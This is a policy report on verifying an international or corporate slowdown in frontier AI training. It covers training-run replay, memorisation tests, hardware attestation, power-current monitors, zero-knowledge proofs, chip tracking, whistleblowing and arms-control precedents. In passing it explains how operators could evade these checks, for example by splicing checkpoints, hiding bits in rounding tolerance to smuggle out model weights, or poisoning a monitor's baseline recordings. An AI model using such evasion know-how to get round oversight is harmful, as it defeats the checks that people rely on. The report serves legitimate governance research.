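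The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of records falsified and hardly at all on the total number of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96% probability. Each check does require more computing and storage for a larger run. Replaying 2% of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would occupy 2,000 chips for another 90 days, and each of the 1,000 checkpoints might take up terabytes.

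A worse weakness of random replay is that one false segment can hide a great deal of training. A developer could report a small run accurately up to segment 500, then switch to a checkpoint from a much longer secret run and report accurately from there. Only the segment where the switch happens would be false, and 20 random replays would have a 2% chance of finding it. The auditor needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment and shows which ones to replay.

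### Testing what the model remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced a test, called proof of training data, meant to let a developer prove which data produced a given set of weights. The developer first fingerprints all the data, and the fingerprints determine both the random starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

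The auditor then uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. For each sampled item, the auditor calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the item.

In an honest transcript, the model's measured memory of a training item tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. In a transcript that joins two runs, the model shows no memory of the data from before the join, and the weights change by a suspiciously large amount there. When Choi and colleagues disguised that change in the weights by inventing intermediate checkpoints, the memory test exposed those too. Testing 1% of the data added 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

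The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and public models of up to a billion. The method has gaps that matter for a slowdown. An auditor can't test whether a model has memorized data that the developer never declared, and replay would miss a modest addition of data confined to a few segments of training. The auditor also sees the data and weights unless the work is done in something like Shavit's trusted cluster. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training and nobody can fix its order in advance. Frontier developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, so this gap is considerably more serious than in 2023.

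In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) greatly reduced the overhead of sampled replay and made it better at catching undeclared data. Their system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays 1% of updates during training, so the developer doesn't need to store a long series of checkpoints. If a developer falsified 300 updates, the system would have a 95% chance of replaying at least one of them. On models of up to 2 billion parameters split between two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

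Liu and Sharma built the system mainly to make research papers more trustworthy. The practical version assumes that the developer can't copy or imitate a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a company or government hiding a frontier run would have the money and motive to attack the program. The system seals each batch of data as it arrives, which might make it easier to extend to reinforcement learning, but an auditor would still have to check that the declared model had generated the text in each batch.

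### Why honest replays disagree

An auditor who repeats a training step exactly may still get a slightly different answer, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently. These differences accumulate over many updates.

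Shavit and Choi and colleagues dealt with this by accepting a replay that ended close enough to the declared checkpoint. A cheat can exploit that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that when auditors allow for rounding in a model's answers, a dishonest operator can conceal about 0.1 bits of information in each token. At that rate, an operator running 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

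The company Gensyn removed the tolerance by making every chip add numbers in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Gensyn trained this way. Anyone can replay any training step on several kinds of hardware and get exactly the same bits. But training ran about five times slower than with standard software, and at that rate a 90-day frontier run would take about 15 months.

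Exact replay takes less computation if the auditor uses the same type of chip, software and settings as the developer. According to Cankaya and colleagues, running a finished model is often already repeatable under those conditions, and DeepSeek has released software that makes a large production model repeatable with apparently little loss of speed. If training can also be made repeatable with little slowdown, the computation required for exact replay could stop being a serious objection. The auditor would still need chips that match the developer's, which are difficult to obtain if the developer designs its own.

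### Chips that report their own work

Protected hardware would make some of this replay unnecessary. A chip with "confidential computing" keeps data encrypted in a closed area and uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which program it has loaded. The auditor checks the signature and learns that the approved program ran, but doesn't see the data. The method is fast, and Nvidia's H100 chips already support it.

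It is better suited to testing a finished model than to certifying a frontier training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reported that existing systems did not support jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had indicated that later products would. An owner with unlimited private access to a chip may also be able to extract its key or change its software. Shavit therefore wanted inspectors to check a random sample of chips for damage, if necessary at a neutral site so that no foreign inspector had to enter a data centre. He calculated that, for a developer with 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a small burden, but many older chips lack the necessary security features.

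An outside sensor can check a chip that has none of these features. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current while the chip answered requests or sat idle. Software then flagged any current that looked different from this baseline, without showing the auditor any code or data. It caught all 188 episodes in which the operator hid training between requests, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

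The monitor's weak point was its reference recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no warning. The test also used only one chip and a very small model. Reinforcement learning would probably be hard to distinguish from serving customers by electrical current. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* takes another approach, with protocols meant to show that a data centre isn't training a frontier model, without stopping it from serving customers.

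### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip or the inspector. The developer seals its data and weights, runs a calculation on them, and produces a short mathematical proof that the stated result is correct. Software creates the proof by rewriting the calculation as a very large set of equations and answering random challenges about them. A false result would almost certainly fail a challenge, and the answers reveal nothing about the sealed data or weights.

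Such a proof takes seconds at most to check but far longer to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of further training takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step. At that ratio, proving a 90-day run on the hardware that performed it would take almost 250 years.

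A developer can prove much more quickly how good the finished model is. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer seals a checkpoint before the auditor chooses some test text, so the developer cannot train the checkpoint on that text. The developer then proves the model's loss on the text without revealing the weights. For a model of 13 billion parameters and a passage of 512 tokens, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. This kind of proof is close to what a slowdown agreement would need for its loss figures, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether it has a better one elsewhere.

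Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs could also cover whole frontier training runs. In their design, the developer would seal intermediate results during training, and the proof would check the arithmetic the GPUs performed instead of a translated version of it. They estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%. They also list 13 unsolved problems. Their design covers dense models, which use every parameter for every token, but some frontier models, including DeepSeek's, do not. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats air-gapped rooms as the main method and zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until the proofs mature, which seems the right order for any agreement that has to start soon.

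Researchers disagree about how much of this technology must be ready before an agreement can work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that many agreements could work without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues thought that a determined state could probably get round the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress. American companies that already admit evaluators could manage with less of this technology. They could seal their compute logs and training transcripts now and let evaluators replay a few segments on site. This would be weaker than Shavit's trusted cluster because the evaluators would rely on the company's own machines, but it would make it much harder for a company to invent a consistent history afterwards.

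### What remains exposed

Even a perfect version of these techniques would reveal that a training run took place, roughly when, and probably how large it was. In Liu and Sharma's system, for example, the certificate gets longer as the model gets larger, so its length reveals the model's approximate size.

The training method is harder to protect than the weights or data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that existing zero-knowledge proofs of training do not hide the procedure, because anyone checking the proof has to know which procedure it covers. Peigné and colleagues propose keeping the specification private, but someone still has to confirm that it describes training that the agreement allows. An inspector who reads the code in a secure room will still know the method afterwards, and may later work for a competitor.

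Yes-or-no answers also reveal more than they seem to. If a rival knows that a model's loss is between 0.70 and 0.80, and an auditor will say whether it is above or below any number the rival chooses, the rival can find the loss to within 0.0001 by asking ten questions. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions, and on how often anyone may ask them, before the first developer seals its records.

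## Looking for work that was not declared

An auditor can replay a declared training run and confirm how much compute it used, yet still know nothing about a second run in another building. The auditor can check the accuracy of the developer's list by starting from its entries, but checking that the list is complete requires searching for anything the developer left off. If the search finds nothing, the auditor may simply have looked in the wrong places.

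Baker and colleagues make the search more manageable by accounting for chips instead of hunting for training runs. A large run needs thousands of AI chips for months. These chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, whereas a dataset or an algorithm fits on a drive and a power line could be supplying anything. If inspectors know where almost all the chips are and what they have been doing, few remain for a secret run. The approach involves four checks:

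1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work kept to the agreement.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large group of undeclared chips.

Sealed records and replays help with the first two, while completeness depends on the last two. A developer that wants to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to get past. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 20% chance of finding hidden chips, the developer will hide chips. In the game described earlier, a 20% chance of detection is too low to deter cheating even for the smaller prize, and raising the other three chances to 99% would not help.

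This is a simplification, since hiding a data centre costs far more than falsifying a log, and a cheat might accept a higher risk to save money. A developer could also commit a small violation of each kind, none large enough to count alone. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each check at about half the overall limit.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, cover all four checks without the other layers. They assume a difficult opponent, a government that can make its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers coordinate their lies.

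| Layer | What it could catch | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Almost any undeclared work on a chip that has them | Work on older or compromised chips | Current features are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared work | Encrypted traffic, and links the taps cannot reach | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
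| Physical sensors | Chips that use more power or time than the declared work needs | Work small enough to fall within the margin of error | Methods are incomplete, and millions of devices may be needed |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other or the declaration | People who lie well | Could start soon |
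| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects, without the other side's help | Whatever the agencies fail to find | Already exists |

The first three layers work poorly for hidden chips, because a sensor reveals nothing about a chip it isn't attached to. To fill this gap, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, or manufacturers would have to build chips or servers that block forbidden work. Refitting the world's existing chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock of frontier chips at 20.2 million.

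Evading one layer can also make a government easier to catch through another. A government that wanted to defeat the security features in its chips would need engineers to find a weakness or alter a design, and any of them might talk. One that put a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built such a facility. A method that a determined government can evade is still useful if evading it requires more people to know the secret.

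Additional layers help more when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they always fail together, for example because the project's staff is small and closely watched, the chance stays at 30%. Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. That seems fair for a power sensor and a whistleblower, but less so for the three layers that depend on people.

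### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. They aim to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A 90-day run would then last about 25 years, which is roughly what would happen if a state that needed 100,000 chips could hide only 1,000. They do not expect to make cheating impossible for a state willing to spend billions of dollars on it.

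Better methods would gradually undo the delay. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a hundredfold handicap would disappear in a little over four years, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips to keep the same protection.

New chips are the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Owners would register each chip and its location, and update the register after a sale. Inspectors would visit data centres to count a random sample of chips and check their identities. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone had moved the chips.

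The chips already in use are a harder problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them, but only 15% to a specific building. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The 100,000-chip run in the earlier example would need about 0.5% of the world's stock. To rule out one such run, a register would therefore have to be more than 99.5% complete, or inspectors would need good evidence that nobody had gathered the missing chips in one place.

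Epoch AI relies on public sources, so governments with access to sales records and customs data should do better. If an agreement prevents anyone from acquiring new chips in secret, inspectors also need to find hidden old chips only once, when the agreement begins.

American companies would find it harder than a state would to hide chips from this kind of accounting. They buy from a few suppliers and rent from a few cloud companies, so most chips should appear in someone else's records as well as their own. An auditor could compare the two sets of records without visiting any sites. For these companies, undeclared work on declared chips is probably a greater concern than hidden chips.

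### Accounting for the work of declared chips

An auditor can compare the time that chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken. The calculation that Baker and colleagues propose is

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

In the earlier example, a developer declared a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips over 90 days. The chips were available for 216 million chip-hours, and at 40% utilisation the run would need all of them. If the developer actually achieved 50%, the run would need only about 173 million chip-hours. The remaining 43 million would be enough for a secret run of about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the 10^25 threshold suggested earlier for declaring a run.

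If the auditor assumes 50% to be safe, an honest developer that achieved only 40% has 43 million chip-hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could offer such a developer technical help to become more efficient. The auditor could also check whether the chips' power use over time matched the declared work. Some margin of error will remain, so the method suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute.

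Network traffic provides separate evidence. In ordinary large-scale training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a chip answering a customer's question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to limit what chips can do, by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer text questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

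Scher and Thiergart think this restriction could be one of the most effective methods if governments needed an agreement soon. But it would interfere with permitted services that send a lot of data, such as video, and new training methods that need less communication could make it less effective. A company that only wanted to show it had slowed down would probably find the restriction too disruptive, since it would still need to train some models.

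Another option works like the power monitor described earlier but also uses network traffic as evidence. Inspectors would need to see the code only briefly, while recording the normal pattern for an approved task. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could be ready in under two years, although it is unclear how specific each pattern would be.

### Searching for hidden sites

Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, and its cooling equipment often distinguishes it from a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images alongside other methods. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group looks for sites in news reports and satellite images, then uses permits and company documents to estimate each site's power and compute.

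404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that, even after a thorough analysis, it may not know who uses a data centre or how much they use. A developer could therefore break a promise in a building that is visible in overhead images. Epoch AI also expects to miss some sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute.

Power use also reveals large sites more easily than small ones. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. A site with 5,000 needs about six megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 labelled data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so a smaller one would not stand out. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so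 the same amount of computing needs less power over time. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centres may be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but they would not rely on it to find smaller ones.

Researchers have barely studied some kinds of site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy underwater data centres are to detect, or whether they could be large enough to train a frontier model. The paper considers heat, sound and images as possible signs of such a centre.

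Inspectors can resolve doubts about satellite images by visiting a site, but they first need to know where to go and have permission to enter. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections for hidden sites, satellite images and financial audits as supplements to the six layers. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from military bases and other kinds of computing, because governments are more likely to admit inspectors to a building that holds no other secrets.

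Scher and Thiergart also estimated how long it would take to design each measure and put it in place:

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year |
| Satellite searches | Under 1 year |
| Tracing purchases and payments | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years |
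| Sensors that measure chip activity | 1–3 years |
| Chips that show their location by their response time over a network | 2–4 years |
| Secure processors in tamper-proof cases attached to AI chips | 2–5 years |

They have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. The estimates assume political will on AI comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without it, even a chip register could take much longer than a year. The estimates also cover only how soon a method could be in use, not how much undeclared work it would detect.

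### What employees could reveal

A frontier model has traditionally needed a large staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, without the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

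If each of 287 people has a 1% chance (*p*) of reporting a secret AI project, the chance that at least one of them does is 94%. With 20 people it is only 18%. The result also depends heavily on loyalty, since lowering *p* to 0.1% for the 287 people reduces the chance of a report to 25%. Nobody knows *p* for a secret AI project, and people who join one are probably less likely to report it than the average employee.

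A good whistleblower programme is designed to increase both numbers. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work there and say whether those parts were true. An engineer who did not know about a secret run might still notice that the declared team or compute budget was wrong.

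*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out that cooling technicians and hardware suppliers also know about data centres. They could reveal hidden chips even if researchers stayed silent. The American Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewards, paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. To discourage false reports, Baker and colleagues would pay only for those that someone can confirm independently. Under an agreement between countries, whistleblowers and their families might also need asylum.

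Inspectors interview people who have not come forward. A group that has agreed on a false story may struggle to keep the details consistent. Interviews could also expose commercial secrets, so the two sides would agree on the permitted questions in advance.

American companies could adopt interviews and whistleblower programmes more quickly than the other methods. METR's team at Anthropic already has employee-like access, and Anthropic could add regular private meetings in which staff checked the company's declarations. OpenAI would first have to relax its limits on assessors' conversations with employees, because those limits would discourage anyone from reporting a secret run.

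National intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments and recruit sources without such permission. Countries with weaker agencies might rely on a stronger country's interest in catching its rival. Companies have no lawful equivalent, so an agreement among companies alone would lack this check.

Every method that relies on people becomes weaker as AI does more of the work. A project that once needed hundreds of researchers might need only a few managers and some maintenance staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a cheating developer could undo that training.

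### Why research is harder to observe than training

The methods Baker and colleagues describe are designed for thousands of chips working for months. A slowdown might also cover research into better algorithms, which can start at a much smaller scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total.

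At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform that many operations in less than four days. The training run in the earlier example takes about 300,000 times as many. Eight chips draw roughly as much power as nine American homes, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. An inspector who found one would still have to work out whether its owner was improving frontier models or doing ordinary science.

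Researchers need more compute to learn which ideas work at scale. Many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important methods help much more at one scale than another. The later stages of research are therefore easier to observe. How much of frontier research inspectors could see depends largely on how much of it requires large experiments, which is not publicly known.

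The number of people with the right skills is also limited, probably to tens of thousands. At present a secret project needs both experts and chips, and inspectors can look for either. If AI systems can eventually do the research themselves, a project will need only chips, some to run experiments and others to run the AI researchers. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

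### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher assumes a much stricter agreement than the slowdowns companies discussed in 2026. Under the draft treaty, governments would ban some kinds of AI research and monitor others. Scher does not specify which research they should ban, but lists 28 ways to gain confidence that nobody is doing banned research.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; leaders' public insistence on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
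| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; records available on request; tests for unexplained gains in capability; secured workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what AI models are asked and answer; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
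| Spread of technology (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting algorithms and data |

Five of these would not normally count as verification. Educating researchers, for example, makes violations less likely but provides no evidence of whether any took place.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for detecting covert projects. Both are established methods that governments could use immediately, as are interviews and signed statements. Five or more employees from different divisions might regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way. These statements would be cheap, but a competent cheat could choose who signed them.

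For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all the research code at a company and report only apparent violations, so human inspectors would not see the company's other methods. A similar system would monitor the work of AI models in case someone asked them for forbidden research. These checks are less ready than checks by human inspectors because the company would have to prove that both systems examined everything, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent a user or model from disguising the work.

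Scher also gives high priority to reviewing large training runs for new methods. A group might develop an algorithm on a few secret chips, but it would need far more chips to train a frontier model with it. If inspectors monitor most large clusters, the algorithm would appear in the code of a declared run. Review could not stop the group from using the algorithm on its secret chips, but it would make the algorithm much less valuable.

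Some of the 28 measures may turn out to be undesirable. Scher does not say which, but warns that governments could use them for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, but monitoring researchers' devices, banning personal phones from their workplaces and running sting operations look much more open to abuse. Scher would sponsor research to improve lie detection, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because it could be abused.

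### Runs and ideas

Inspectors could verify a slowdown in large training runs much more confidently than a slowdown in research. Someone has to make, sell, install and power the chips for a large run, and each step leaves evidence outside the developer's control. A research idea may leave only a few pages of notes and a short experiment as evidence. Scher thinks criminal penalties might cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. A voluntary agreement among companies would lack that deterrent.

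Companies that want to slow down would therefore do better to reserve firm limits for large training runs. They could report how much compute they use for research, and auditors could ask staff whether the reports were true. Unused discoveries would still accumulate during the slowdown, but a review of the first large runs afterward could show, before the new models finished training, which discoveries developers were using.

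## How arms-control treaties exchanged data

Rival governments have exchanged figures about their secret forces since the 1970s. They began with nuclear missiles and later added troops, chemical weapons and biological laboratories. Some governments cheated, so the record gives a fair idea of which reports a rival can trust.

| Regime | What members declared | To whom and how often | How others checked | Cheating found or alleged |
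|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Very little | No regular exchange | Satellites | Disputed accusations, none of a massive breach |
| SALT II (1979) | Launchers and bombers | Each other, with regular updates planned | Satellites | A banned Soviet missile and too many launchers, according to the US |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Medium-range missiles and their sites | Each other, every six months | Satellites and inspections | A banned Russian missile, according to the US |
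| New START (2011–2026) | Long-range missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads | Each other, every six months, with notices of changes | Satellites and inspections | Russia refused inspections and may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit |
| Vienna Document (since 1990) | Troops, major weapons and large exercises | All members, yearly, with notice of exercises | Inspections and visits | Understated Russian exercises, according to Western governments |
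| Open Skies (2002) | Members opened their territory to flights | Images available to all members | The flights themselves | Russian limits on some flights |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Weapons stocks and relevant chemical plants | An international agency, at entry and then yearly | Agency inspectors | Syria used sarin after declaring its stocks |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Laboratories, outbreaks, vaccine plants and past programmes | A UN office, yearly since 1987 | Nobody | A huge Soviet weapons programme |
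| Nuclear safeguards (since the 1970s) | Nuclear material and where it is | The IAEA, regularly | IAEA inspectors | Secret facilities in Iraq and several other countries |

### SALT and the first agreed figures

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a first agreement on offensive missiles. SALT I froze the number of launchers, such as underground silos, but did not state how many land-based launchers either side had. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman later modelled. Each side therefore counted the other's launchers with its own satellites. Launchers were the practical thing to limit because a satellite can photograph a silo but not the warheads inside it.

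The Soviet Union kept some military information secret even from its own diplomats. Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* transcribes a 1994 conference at which Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, said that Soviet negotiators had never offered a figure for their nuclear arms, but had waited for the American figures and then agreed with them or adjusted them. In another session, published by the National Security Archive, he recalled using the Western name "Backfire" for a Soviet bomber in his telegrams to Moscow because he did not know the Russian one.

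SALT II, which the two presidents signed in June 1979, included an agreed data base. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the figures for 1 November 1978:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |

Each government also signed a statement of its own forces on the day of the treaty, so Dobrynin exaggerated slightly. The Soviet statement listed 608 launchers for land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads, 32 more than in November, so even this sparse exchange gave some idea of how quickly the number was rising. Law Insider's *Agreed Statement* reproduces a clause under which a joint commission would maintain the data base at each regular session.

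The American government probably learned little from the figures that it didn't already know from satellites. But both governments had now signed the same count, based on the same definitions, so neither could later dispute the starting point. AI developers could start the same way, by exchanging chip totals that outsiders can already estimate.

The Senate never ratified SALT II, though both sides broadly observed it until 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan abandoned it that year, alleging that the Soviet Union had built a second new type of missile, exceeded the launcher limit and encrypted data from missile tests. Without inspections, the two sides had no agreed way to settle such charges.

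### Inspections under New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, describes it as the first treaty to require full and detailed data on the weapons and reliable verification of their destruction. The START I treaty of 1991 applied similar methods to long-range missiles, on which both countries' security depended more heavily. The two sides assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads under START I, while their inspectors counted the actual warheads under New START.

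New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Every six months, the two sides exchanged a database of their forces and their locations. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes. *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 American government summary, gives the example of a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, which helped the United States track it by satellite.

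Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that ten of these could be "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two", which covered weapons not deployed. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked warheads in a Type One inspection:

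1. The host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The host opened the missile's front end, with a soft cover over the warheads to hide their design, a detail that comes from Baker.
4. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration.

The host had to commit to figures for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose. This method worked much better against large-scale cheating than against a small excess. If a government had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks a year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. The chance would fall to about 10% if only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads.

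*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) records that the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under the treaty by 1 February 2023. That is nearly six notifications a day. All the inspections took place before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, so the two countries had used almost every inspection the treaty allowed up to then.

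New START had the United States and Russia exchange data from missile test flights, although its chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought this data was no longer needed to check compliance. According to Baker, she explained that some senators wanted it because it had been central to START I. AI companies could make a similar mistake by exchanging figures that they already collect but that are of little use in checking a slowdown.

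### The end of New START

The exchange under New START broke down over a dispute that had little to do with missile numbers. In August 2022, the United States tried to resume inspections. Russia exempted all its facilities, saying that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The American government denied this. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission and blamed American policy for poor relations. On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty but would keep to the numerical limits.

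The United States stopped sending its six-monthly data in March and most notifications in June to press Russia to return to the treaty, though it voluntarily published its totals in May. Both governments had separate reasons to avoid mistaking a missile test for an attack, and the State Department (2023) said the United States would keep giving notice of launches under a 1988 agreement.

American officials still had satellites and intelligence after the suspension, so it offers an unusual test of how much the exchange had added. For 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits. But it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year and could not be certain. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit, so an increase of two would have been a breach. The department conceded that inspections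 and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

Losing the declarations therefore mattered most near the limit. An AI agreement whose participants worked just below a strict limit would have the same weakness, especially if outsiders could detect only large violations. Participants could reduce this weakness by setting the limit some way below the level that would worry them.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States had not formally answered Russia's offer to observe the limits informally for another year. Russia then said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. This pledge is conditional, like Anthropic's, but the two sides have no agreed way to check each other. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that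 negotiations on a replacement had not begun by late September.

### Troops, flights and chemicals

The Vienna Document applies the same idea to conventional forces in Europe and the Central Asian states. The United States and Canada take part but do not have to report forces stationed in North America. Each year, the participants exchange figures on their troops, the troops' locations and their major weapons. They also give at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or more troops, and must invite observers to those with 13,000 or more. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise. Western governments thought the true number was several times higher and suspected the organisers of dividing one exercise into several. A developer could split a training run in the same way to stay under a reporting threshold.

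The document also lets a member ask another for an explanation of unusual military activity, due within 48 hours. Ukraine did this in February 2022, when Russian troops were massing near its border. Russia did not reply, which was itself a warning, and invaded later that month.

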